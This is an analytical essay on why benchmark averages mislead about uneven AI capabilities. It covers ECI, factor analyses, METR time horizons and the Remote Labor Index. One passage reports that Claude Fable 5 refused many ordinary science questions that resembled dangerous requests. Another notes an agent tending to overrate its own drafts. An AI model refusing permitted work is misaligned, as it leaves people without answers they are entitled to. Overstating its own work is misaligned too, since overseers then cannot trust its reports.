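|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 35 |
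| Model Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by their averages would show a tie, although Model P gets four in five chart questions wrong. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, would separate the models (57 against 70), but readers would need the score for each domain to see which one was weak.

### What item-level results reveal

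Averages can hide gaps within a single benchmark too. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy without any change in its ability. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six found.

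A simple average also gives every task the same weight, which may not suit the score's intended use. BIG-bench, for example, is a collection of more than 200 tasks, and understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning in its overall score.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish the result for every item, label each item with features that might affect performance, and break down scores by those features. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar argument and presents an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items, so publishing such data at scale is feasible.

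Detailed breakdowns can also produce false gaps. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on a 1,000-question test, and someone divides the test into 40 topics of 25 questions each. The model has about a 74% chance of scoring 76% or lower on at least one topic through bad luck alone. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the features for a breakdown in advance where possible and allowing for the number of comparisons. Testers can also write new questions on the low-scoring topic and see whether the gap remains.

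### Tests dominated by one subject

A benchmark's average depends on how many questions it has on each subject. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology outweighs physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science in ARC-Easy, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

In a hypothetical test of this kind, 80% of the questions are about biology and 5% are about each of the other four subjects. A model that scores 90% in biology and 50% in everything else gets 82% overall, beating one that scores 78% in every subject. If each subject had equal weight, the first model would score 58%, 20 points behind the second.

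Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called harmony to warn readers about such tests. They group the questions according to how similarly a model responds to them, then calculate the model's accuracy aᵢ on each group and the group's share wᵢ of the test. If μ is the overall accuracy, each group gets a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

The weights add up to 1, and b controls how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. With k groups,

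harmony = −(1 / log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Harmony is 1 when the weights are equal and falls towards 0 as one group dominates. If the three domains in the opening example are groups of equal size, Model Q's harmony is 1 and Model P's is 0.63.

However, harmony depends on the relative sizes of the groups in a test as well as on how uneven the model is. A model with 70% accuracy on each of three groups is uniform, but if the groups make up 90%, 5% and 5% of the test, its harmony is 0.36, which is lower than Model P's. With two equally large groups, harmony is always 1, the highest possible score, because both accuracies are equally far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a model with 90% accuracy in microbiology and 50% in plant biology as an example of a misleading average, but if those were the only two groups and equally large, the model's harmony would also be 1.

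They also calculated harmony for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed about the same on high-harmony benchmarks and changed significantly on low-harmony ones. This supports the idea that repetitive questions distort some scores, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because they removed a larger share of questions from the low-harmony benchmarks. Accuracy by subject is easier to interpret and lets readers choose their own weights.

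### A user with different tasks

Even a balanced test can mislead someone whose work involves a different mix of tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper with the bridge example, models an organisation that chooses an AI system by its benchmark score. In the model, the system does worse at work than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

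The arithmetic is simple if we know the score in each domain:

user's average − benchmark average = Σ (share of user's tasks − share of benchmark) × score

In the opening example, each domain makes up a third of the benchmark. Model P would average 50 in an office whose work is 20% law, 20% mathematics and 60% charts, which is 20 points below its benchmark average. In an office whose work is 45% law, 45% mathematics and 10% charts, it would average 87.5. Model Q would average 70 in both offices, because the mix of tasks doesn't change the average of a model that scores the same in every domain.

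The mix of tasks also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Raising Model P's chart score by 10 points would add 3.3 points to its benchmark average but 6 points to its average weighted for the first office. Gans concludes that AI providers should report performance by task category so that organisations can weight the results themselves. Organisations would also need to know their own mix of tasks, and few could state it accurately without checking.

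Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. If the bridge had twice as many pylons, its spans of 2 and 8 metres would shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Gans points out that a traveller would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans. The crossing would be safer, but the long spans would be just as long relative to the average. This result assumes that progress shortens every span by the same proportion, but a developer who knows where the long spans are could shorten those first.

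### Ceilings, real and false

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this usually happens within one to three years. A model that scores 99.5% makes a quarter as many errors as one that scores 98%, but their scores differ by only 1.5 points.

Saturation can hide a peak in a capability profile. If people average 90% on a reading test and 40% on a mathematics test, a system that answers everything correctly leads them by 10 points in reading and 60 in mathematics. Its reading may be as far beyond human ability as its mathematics, but the reading test has no questions hard enough to show it.

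Wrong answer keys put the ceiling below 100%. If a share w of the listed answers is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores only 1 − w. A model with true accuracy a that never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key scores

observed = a × (1 − w)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 96% in both law and chemistry, and the answer key is wrong for 1% of the law questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The observed scores are about 95% and 84%, so the model falsely appears weaker in chemistry. A model that scores higher than the percentage of questions with correct keys must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorized them.

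Adversarial filtering makes the problem worse. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. If a hypothetical 3% of the 70,000 questions tried for Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answers and all of those passed the screening, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Reviewers had a chance to catch such errors later.

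The level at which scores flatten out is an unreliable guide to a benchmark's true ceiling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best scores on several benchmarks. The estimated ceilings were 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on many subjects, 92% for GPQA Diamond, and 104% for the programming test HumanEval. The HumanEval estimate is impossible. The GPQA Diamond estimate was too low, since the best score in the data for *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) had reached 94.6% by August 2026. Finding the true ceiling requires people to check the answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier work that corrected widespread labelling errors in popular benchmarks, including MMLU.

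### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A composite index can get around saturation by combining easy tests with hard ones. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview* of the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the current one.

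Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

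Two of the benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The first two rows of this table come from Epoch AI, and the other two are new calculations with the same formula:

| Model's ECI | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98.4% | 83% |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% |

Going from 140 to 150 adds 47 points on ARC-AGI, while going from 165 to 175 adds less than 2. The two stronger models still differ by about 9 points on WeirdML. To avoid relying on very low or very high scores, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to put the benchmarks on a common scale, are between 10% and 90%.

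The index is useful for tracking general progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores from the original version accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Faults in the benchmarks still affect the index, including errors in the answer keys and scores that developers have raised by training for the test. Because the index uses one score per benchmark, splitting a test into two similar halves would also roughly double that test's influence.

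### What one number drops

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Predictions from their index were too low for some Claude models on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and too high for several on GeoBench, which uses images. These strengths and weaknesses appear as prediction errors because the index gives each model only one number.

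Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have been consistently stronger in software than their general ECI would suggest. They have been weaker in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These separate indices compare models with other models, not with people. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI also scales all the separate indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they would not show it if every developer's models improved twice as fast in software as in mathematics.

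The general index can hide a shared weakness in a similar way. Suppose people find a reading test and a picture test equally easy, but every model does far worse on the picture test. The program can fit all the scores by giving the picture test a higher difficulty. The models' estimated capabilities then don't reflect their trouble with pictures, because the index measures how hard a test is for AI, not for people.

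A single capability scale works poorly when it includes both people and models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. On a single scale, whoever ranks higher should do better on both. To fit people and models on one scale anyway, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people, which removes much of the evidence of jaggedness.

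They then built a version with four separate abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale did. However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the results depend partly on assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The best models of August 2026 were above the average person in fluid intelligence in six of the ten runs and below in the other four. Including more abilities is more realistic but requires more data than anyone has collected.

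### Searching for a general factor

Researchers can test how much of the variation in AI models' scores a single number explains. They collect many models' scores on many tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, explains much of the variation. Psychologists find such a factor in human test scores, where it typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

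Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion for language models, finding three factors that they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Later studies, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), have mostly found one dominant factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
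|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the number of tests affects them. In principal component analysis, the method Krakauer used, if every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains

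(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 51% for 50 tests.

The three factors in the 2023 study correlated positively with each other, from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could also lie behind them. The evidence for exactly three was weak because the sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly. All the AI models tested were from early 2023 or before.

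The choice of models also affects the size of the general factor. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so time accounts for some of the general factor but not most of it.

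Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in models' scores on a public leaderboard largely reflects their number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. A statistical model that treated size separately fitted the scores better, and the dominant factor disappeared. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, though the gains shrank as size increased.

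The tests may be too similar as well. The 75% result comes from ten popular benchmarks, and the paper that reports it warns that many of them measure the same thing. Adding very different tests could weaken the factor even if the models stayed the same.

Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialized, because on a set of four tests the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second group had only four models, so the first component had to explain at least a third of the variance whatever their scores were. Saturation could also cause such a fall, because once all the models are near the maximum score, the real differences between them shrink and random errors make up more of the remaining variation.

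Removing the general factor from test scores can make abilities seem to trade off against each other even when they don't. Krakauer also found that, after removing the general factor from five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts on each test, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

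### A perfect correlation with a 60-point gap

Even a very strong general factor doesn't show that a model's profile is flat. In this invented example, each new model is better than the last at both tasks:

| | Law | Charts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 65 | 5 | 60 |
| Second model | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Third model | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| Fourth model | 95 | 35 | 60 |

The correlation between law and chart scores is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model scores 60 points lower on charts than on law. If people score 80 on both tests, the fourth model is 15 points above them on law and 45 points below them on charts.

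The factor doesn't reflect this gap because a correlation depends only on how far each score is from the average on the same test. Subtracting 60 points from every chart score lowers the chart average by 60 too, so those distances stay the same. The correlation would still be 1 if chart scores rose by only 2 points each time law scores rose by 10, even though the gap would grow from 60 to 84 points over the four models.

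A weak general factor doesn't prove that models are jagged either. If four models all had a true ability of 80% on every test, their scores would differ only by chance. The correlations between tests would then be close to zero on average, although each model was perfectly even. Factor studies measure how models differ from each other, not how much one model's abilities vary.

### The case for a general factor

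Ilić and Gignac see shared variance as evidence of generality. They point out that psychologists find a general factor among people at every level of ability, so general intelligence in humans doesn't mean reaching a particular standard. By analogy, the test for a general ability in AI systems should be whether models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. They add that a reliable factor would justify giving each model an overall score.

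This is a reasonable definition, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. All ten of Krakauer's correlations remained positive after the trend over time was removed, so a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its age tended to be unusually good at programming too. There would be little reason for this if developers improved models only by training them for one test at a time. If size explains much of the factor, that also supports a kind of generality, because making a model larger would then improve many abilities at once.

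A general factor therefore helps people choose between models. If one model has a much higher overall score than another, it will probably do better on most tests of the same kind, including some that neither has been evaluated on. This prediction is less reliable for tests unlike those in the study and for specialized models.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training. Either way, the factor doesn't show whether a model is as good with charts as it is at law, compared with people. That comparison requires human scores in both domains, which most factor studies don't include.

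## Which gaps and peaks remain after correction

A gap or peak in an AI system's abilities counts as remaining if it still appears under five conditions. First, comparable people took every test. Second, nobody picked the questions because a model failed them, and the answers had not leaked. Third, the model received the task in a form it could read. Fourth, it had good tools and enough computing budget. Fifth, the testers ran each question several times.

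Few studies of models released from 2023 to 2026 meet all five criteria. TheoPhysEval used unpublished, unfiltered physics problems but ran each agent only once per condition and had no human comparison group. Humanity's First Exam has repeated trials but kept only questions that models had failed.

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol that comes close to the full standard. It requires private test questions, several formats for each ability, identical conditions for people and AI, and an independent audit of both the tasks and the results. Its error bars would have to account for random variation between runs, badly made tasks, and tests that miss the intended ability. But nobody appears to have published a profile of a real system made this way, so for now, conclusions about which gaps and peaks remain have to rest on studies that meet some of the conditions.

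### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR's time horizons are well suited to comparing domains because they measure every task in the same unit, human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method from software to other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks. For most of these benchmarks, METR estimated how long people need for each task and calculated models' 50% horizons from published scores.

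| Domain | 50% horizon of leading models, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website like a person | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Time horizons are not meaningful for questions about videos, because a video's length has little effect on success. One model correctly answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes and still answered 67% correctly for videos lasting half an hour to an hour.

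The gap in computer use looks smaller when measured in calendar time. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years. This matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

The human times come from very different sources. Skilled professionals attempted most of the software tasks, whereas the times for OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, come from the lengths of demonstrations. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the times for the contest problems from how a strong student would divide up a three-hour exam. These are poor baselines, but an error that doubled or halved the human times would only double or halve the horizons, which is far too little to produce a 50-fold gap.

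METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it also had to guess how steeply success falls with task length. It assumed that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as in its software tasks. This assumption matters little here because the best systems scored near 50%. If all the tasks were equally long and a model solved 40% of them, the weakest slope METR considers meaningful would cut the model's estimated time horizon roughly in half.

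The cause of the gap is less certain than its size. OSWorld attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so agents may often have known what to do but missed the button. But the horizon was just as short on WebArena, where agents can read web pages as text, so poor clicking can't be the whole explanation.

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still gave the 40-to-100-fold figure in the present tense in November 2026, but scores on OSWorld have risen substantially. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that people scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds, and that the best systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%. The agent-tracking site gentic.news lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8% on a corrected version of the benchmark, above the human baseline of 72.4%. Some of that score came from better testing, since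 it followed a fix to the model's zoom tool and a higher limit on its output per turn.

Computer-use scores have caught up with people's, but the gap measured by time horizon may not have closed at all. The rise in score from 40% to 83% multiplies the odds of success by about 7.3. Under METR's assumed slope, that equals 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about a tenfold increase. Over roughly the same period, the software horizon grew twelvefold, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On this rough calculation, computer use would be about as far behind software as before.

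Both answers have the same weakness. OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes, which is too short to show whether an agent could work through several hours of clicking. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the longer workflows in *OSWorld2.0* for this reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% on part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, but that score includes partial credit. An agent that completes nine of ten steps in an expense claim may earn most of the marks without filing the claim.

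### How solid is the peak in software?

There are signs that METR's comparison also exaggerates the gap by overstating AI's ability at software. The people whose completion times METR used as its human baseline were new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and notes that someone already familiar with the work would be faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore replace less than two hours of an experienced employee's time.

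The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists some things the tasks leave out, such as limited resources, incomplete information and coordination with other agents.

METR's time horizons also have statistical problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which all of 2025's frontier progress occurred. The choice of tasks also affects how far apart models appear. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' horizons on the old and new versions of the task set. On the fitted line, a tenfold difference between two models on the old version becomes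 a 16-fold difference on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 25.

These problems don't account for the whole software peak. Even if tidy tasks inflated the software horizon fivefold, it would still have been at least eight times as long as the computer-use horizon in 2025. But the 40- to 100-fold gap comes from comparing two sets of benchmarks, and the gap for real jobs could be quite different.

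### From six freelance projects to 99

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests real jobs more directly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis by buying past work from freelancers and collecting more online. Each project includes a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

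| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The second result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The third comes from Anthropic, whose table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

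Many of the failures in 2025 seem to involve file formats and tools. Evaluators found corrupted, empty or unusable files in 17.6% of the AI deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, poor quality in 45.6%, and inconsistencies (such as a house that changes appearance between views) in 14.8%. A deliverable could have more than one problem.

File problems alone can't explain the low scores. If every corrupted file had contained perfect work, the average automation rate would have risen from about 2% to about 20%. Corrupted or incomplete work made up at most 53% of all deliverables. Since evaluators rejected about 98%, roughly 45% or more must have been readable and complete but not good enough.

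The tools also mattered. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects (four) when it worked through a command line and 0.8% (two) when it operated a graphical desktop. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor if it needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, because the first tended to overrate its own work. Fable 5 still failed 84% of the projects, which is hard to attribute to a minimal set-up.

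The accuracy of the grading is less certain. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers rechecked every deliverable marked as successful, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

Automated grading would have been less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators had scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D file, and operating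 3D software is one of the skills that AI judges also lack.

The choice of tasks affects the score in both directions. The index excludes back-end programming, which current models would probably do well at, because evaluators can't easily check it on a web platform. It also excludes work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team, which models might do badly.

The test sets a demanding standard by comparing each AI deliverable with finished work by a specialist in that kind of project. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short, and an animator asked to design a ring would probably fail completely. Humans would therefore score below 100%, so Fable 5.2's 59% failure rate overstates how far it falls behind an ordinary freelancer.

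The most detailed evidence of remaining failures comes from Fable 5, not its successor. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables, none of which a client would have accepted. One, an engagement ring, was much better than earlier models' attempts but had crude prongs. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

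For all three models tested in mid-2026, success did not fall as the human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for the index. The result is some of the best evidence that unevenness between kinds of work is real, since the projects came from actual commissions and nobody chose them to make models fail. It also limits METR's method, because human time predicts AI success fairly well within software but poorly across a mixture of occupations.

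### Tests that combine several controls

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has combined several corrections in one evaluation. According to Costa, CAISI gave the models fixed agent software and controlled how many tokens they could use, weighting different kinds of tokens differently. It used non-public tasks and reported the full cost of getting a result. It then combined the results using the kind of statistical model used for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

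This design deals with leaked answers, unequal budgets and saturated tests together, while most published comparisons handle one at a time. But fixed software that suits one company's models may hold back another's, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. Costa's list of controls also doesn't include a human baseline, so the design compares models only with one another.

Independent replication is just as rare. Costa collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress up to August 2026, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon work, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the collection. By a standard index of concentration, the collection is about as varied as one drawn equally from two sources.

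Two late-2026 comparisons, each testing a different version of GPT-6 Astra, found the model relatively weak at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, 166 overall and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields and found that GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but was weak at software engineering. Because different testers found this weakness using different tasks, it is probably real, but only relative to other AI systems.

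Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the standard expected of an employee, though two of them topped Epoch AI's capability index.

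Those tasks are realistic, and models have to find the relevant background themselves. But they come from one small research organisation, and the employee standard is based on what an employer expects, not on how employees scored when tested. A typical employee's first draft might also lack some of the missing 35%.

Robotics is the hardest area to judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". On the simulated test RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, while the three other models with a published score were between 27.6% and 39.4%. That is a large improvement, but only over other models. No robotics test from late 2026 appears to have given people and AI the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of Moravec's original gap remains.

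### Better measurement or better models?

A gap that disappears was an artifact only if better measurement removed it. If a newer model closed the gap, it was real while it lasted. When both the model and the set-up have changed, the rise in score has two parts:

rise = (old model, new set-up − old model, old set-up) + (new model, new set-up − old model, new set-up)

The first bracket is the effect of measurement, and the second is the effect of a better model. Calculating them requires running the old model in the new set-up, which testers rarely do because it costs money and few customers care about an old model. OpenAI did it for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points only from keeping its reasoning between moves.

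Nobody appears to have published a Remote Labor Index score for the older models with the new set-up. Such a score probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the low score in 2025 was mostly accurate. Even if the new set-up had quadrupled Manus's score to 10%, better models would still account for about 31 of the 39 points gained since October 2025.

Safety features can make a model look much less knowledgeable than it is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions because they resembled requests for dangerous information. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI first sent refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and the two models together scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the second-best result. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. The refusals matter to someone who needs an answer, but they aren't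 evidence that the model doesn't know the science.

The next table applies these distinctions to some well-known claims. "Real, since closed" marks a gap that existed until models improved, so it fits none of the three kinds of artifact.

| Claim | Correction or later test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was in the top tenth on the bar exam | Compare it with people who passed | 45th to 48th percentile | Spurious |
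| An irrelevant detail ruins models' arithmetic | Remove details that might matter | Drop of 0 to 2 points | Spurious |
| GPT-5.6 Sol could barely learn new games | Let it keep its reasoning | 38%, up from 13%; average person about 48% | Mostly spurious |
| o3 couldn't work out the rules of simple grid puzzles | Give it the grids as text | 77%, up from 6% | Misattributed |
| Claude Fable 5 was poor at graduate-level science | Send refused questions to another model | 93%, up from 56% | Misattributed |
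| The best models almost never fail simple questions | Require 16 correct answers in a row | 96% in mathematics, 79% with images | Hidden |
| Chatbots can't count the letters in a word | Test newer models | Few mistakes on short words | Real, since closed |
| AI agents can't do simple tasks on a computer | Newer models, better tools | 83% on short tasks; people 72% | Real, since closed |
| AI can do almost no freelance projects | Newer models, better tools | 41%, up from 2.5% | Remaining, but smaller |
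| Leading models fail visual tasks that people find easy | Give people the same tasks | Best model 11%, people 96% | Remaining |
| GPT-6 Astra can do research calculations in physics | Unpublished problems, no web access | 92% | Remaining |

The claims in the table are there because they became famous, and famous claims attract people who want to check them. Unexamined claims could be more or less reliable, so the share of spurious gaps in the table is not a good estimate of the share among all reported gaps.

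The last three verdicts are also less certain than the first two. The freelance projects have no score for a second professional. Only three people took the visual test, and the physicists who wrote the research problems did not give them to colleagues. But the remaining differences are too large for modest corrections to remove. Erasing the visual gap would take a correction of 85 points.

### Will the unevenness last?

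Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a "structural property" of current AI designs and of the practice of improving models by making them larger. If they are right, neither better measurement nor bigger models of the same kind will remove it.

The evidence Morris and colleagues cite for this is thin. One source found that large language models acquire some abilities that nobody could predict from smaller ones, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers attribute this unpredictability to how the tests were scored. Another found blind spots in neural networks in 2013, long before modern chatbots. Neither source compares a model's profile with people's. The only profile Morris and colleagues calculate became smoother from one model to the next.

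A plausible explanation for the remaining gaps is that training with automatically checked answers may sharpen a model in areas where checking is easy. Programming and mathematics have good automatic checks, while judging a ring design takes a person with taste. METR makes a related point about benchmarks, whose tasks are usually cheap to run and score and so are easy to train for. But difficulty in checking clearly doesn't prevent progress, though it may slow it, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to check automatically, rose 16-fold in about a year.

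The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that unevenness will last and that it matters in practice. The second claim has strong support. If a model does nine steps of a ten-step job perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only 40% of the time, it will complete the job 40% of the time, even though its average success rate across the steps is 94%. Epoch AI's results on its own work fit this pattern, since the models that led its index still fell short of what it expects from employees.

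Unevenness can persist even if every particular gap is temporary. In METR's 2025 figures, computer use was improving about as fast as software. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and computer use reaches any given level about two years after software. Self-driving was improving much more slowly. If software doubles every four months and driving every 20, then in 20 months software improves by a factor of 32 and driving by a factor of 2, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold.

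Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the idea of a jagged frontier in 2023, thinks the frontier has moved. In his November 2026 essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that the remaining weaknesses lie less in simple errors than in taste and judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after giving it tasks that included hacking some hardware, starting a profitable business and doing original academic research.

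The freelance projects partly support Mollick. Typical failures in 2025 included delivering an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, whereas Fable 5's ring failed on the quality of its design. METR's November tests also give him some support, since models could carry out very long tasks but designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. However, the best models still made simple errors on Humanity's First Exam, where they misjudged positions and miscounted objects in pictures. Taste is also harder to measure than counting, and graders often disagree about it. When evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compared two AI deliverables, they agreed only 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

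A fourth view is that jaggedness is largely a product of measurement, or else a passing stage. The first explanation fits several of the most famous cases, but not the freelance projects or the visual tasks. The second is harder to dismiss. METR thought in 2025 that even in fields where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. But experts disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields, according to the International AI Safety Report, and most of the evidence about reasoning techniques comes from those two.

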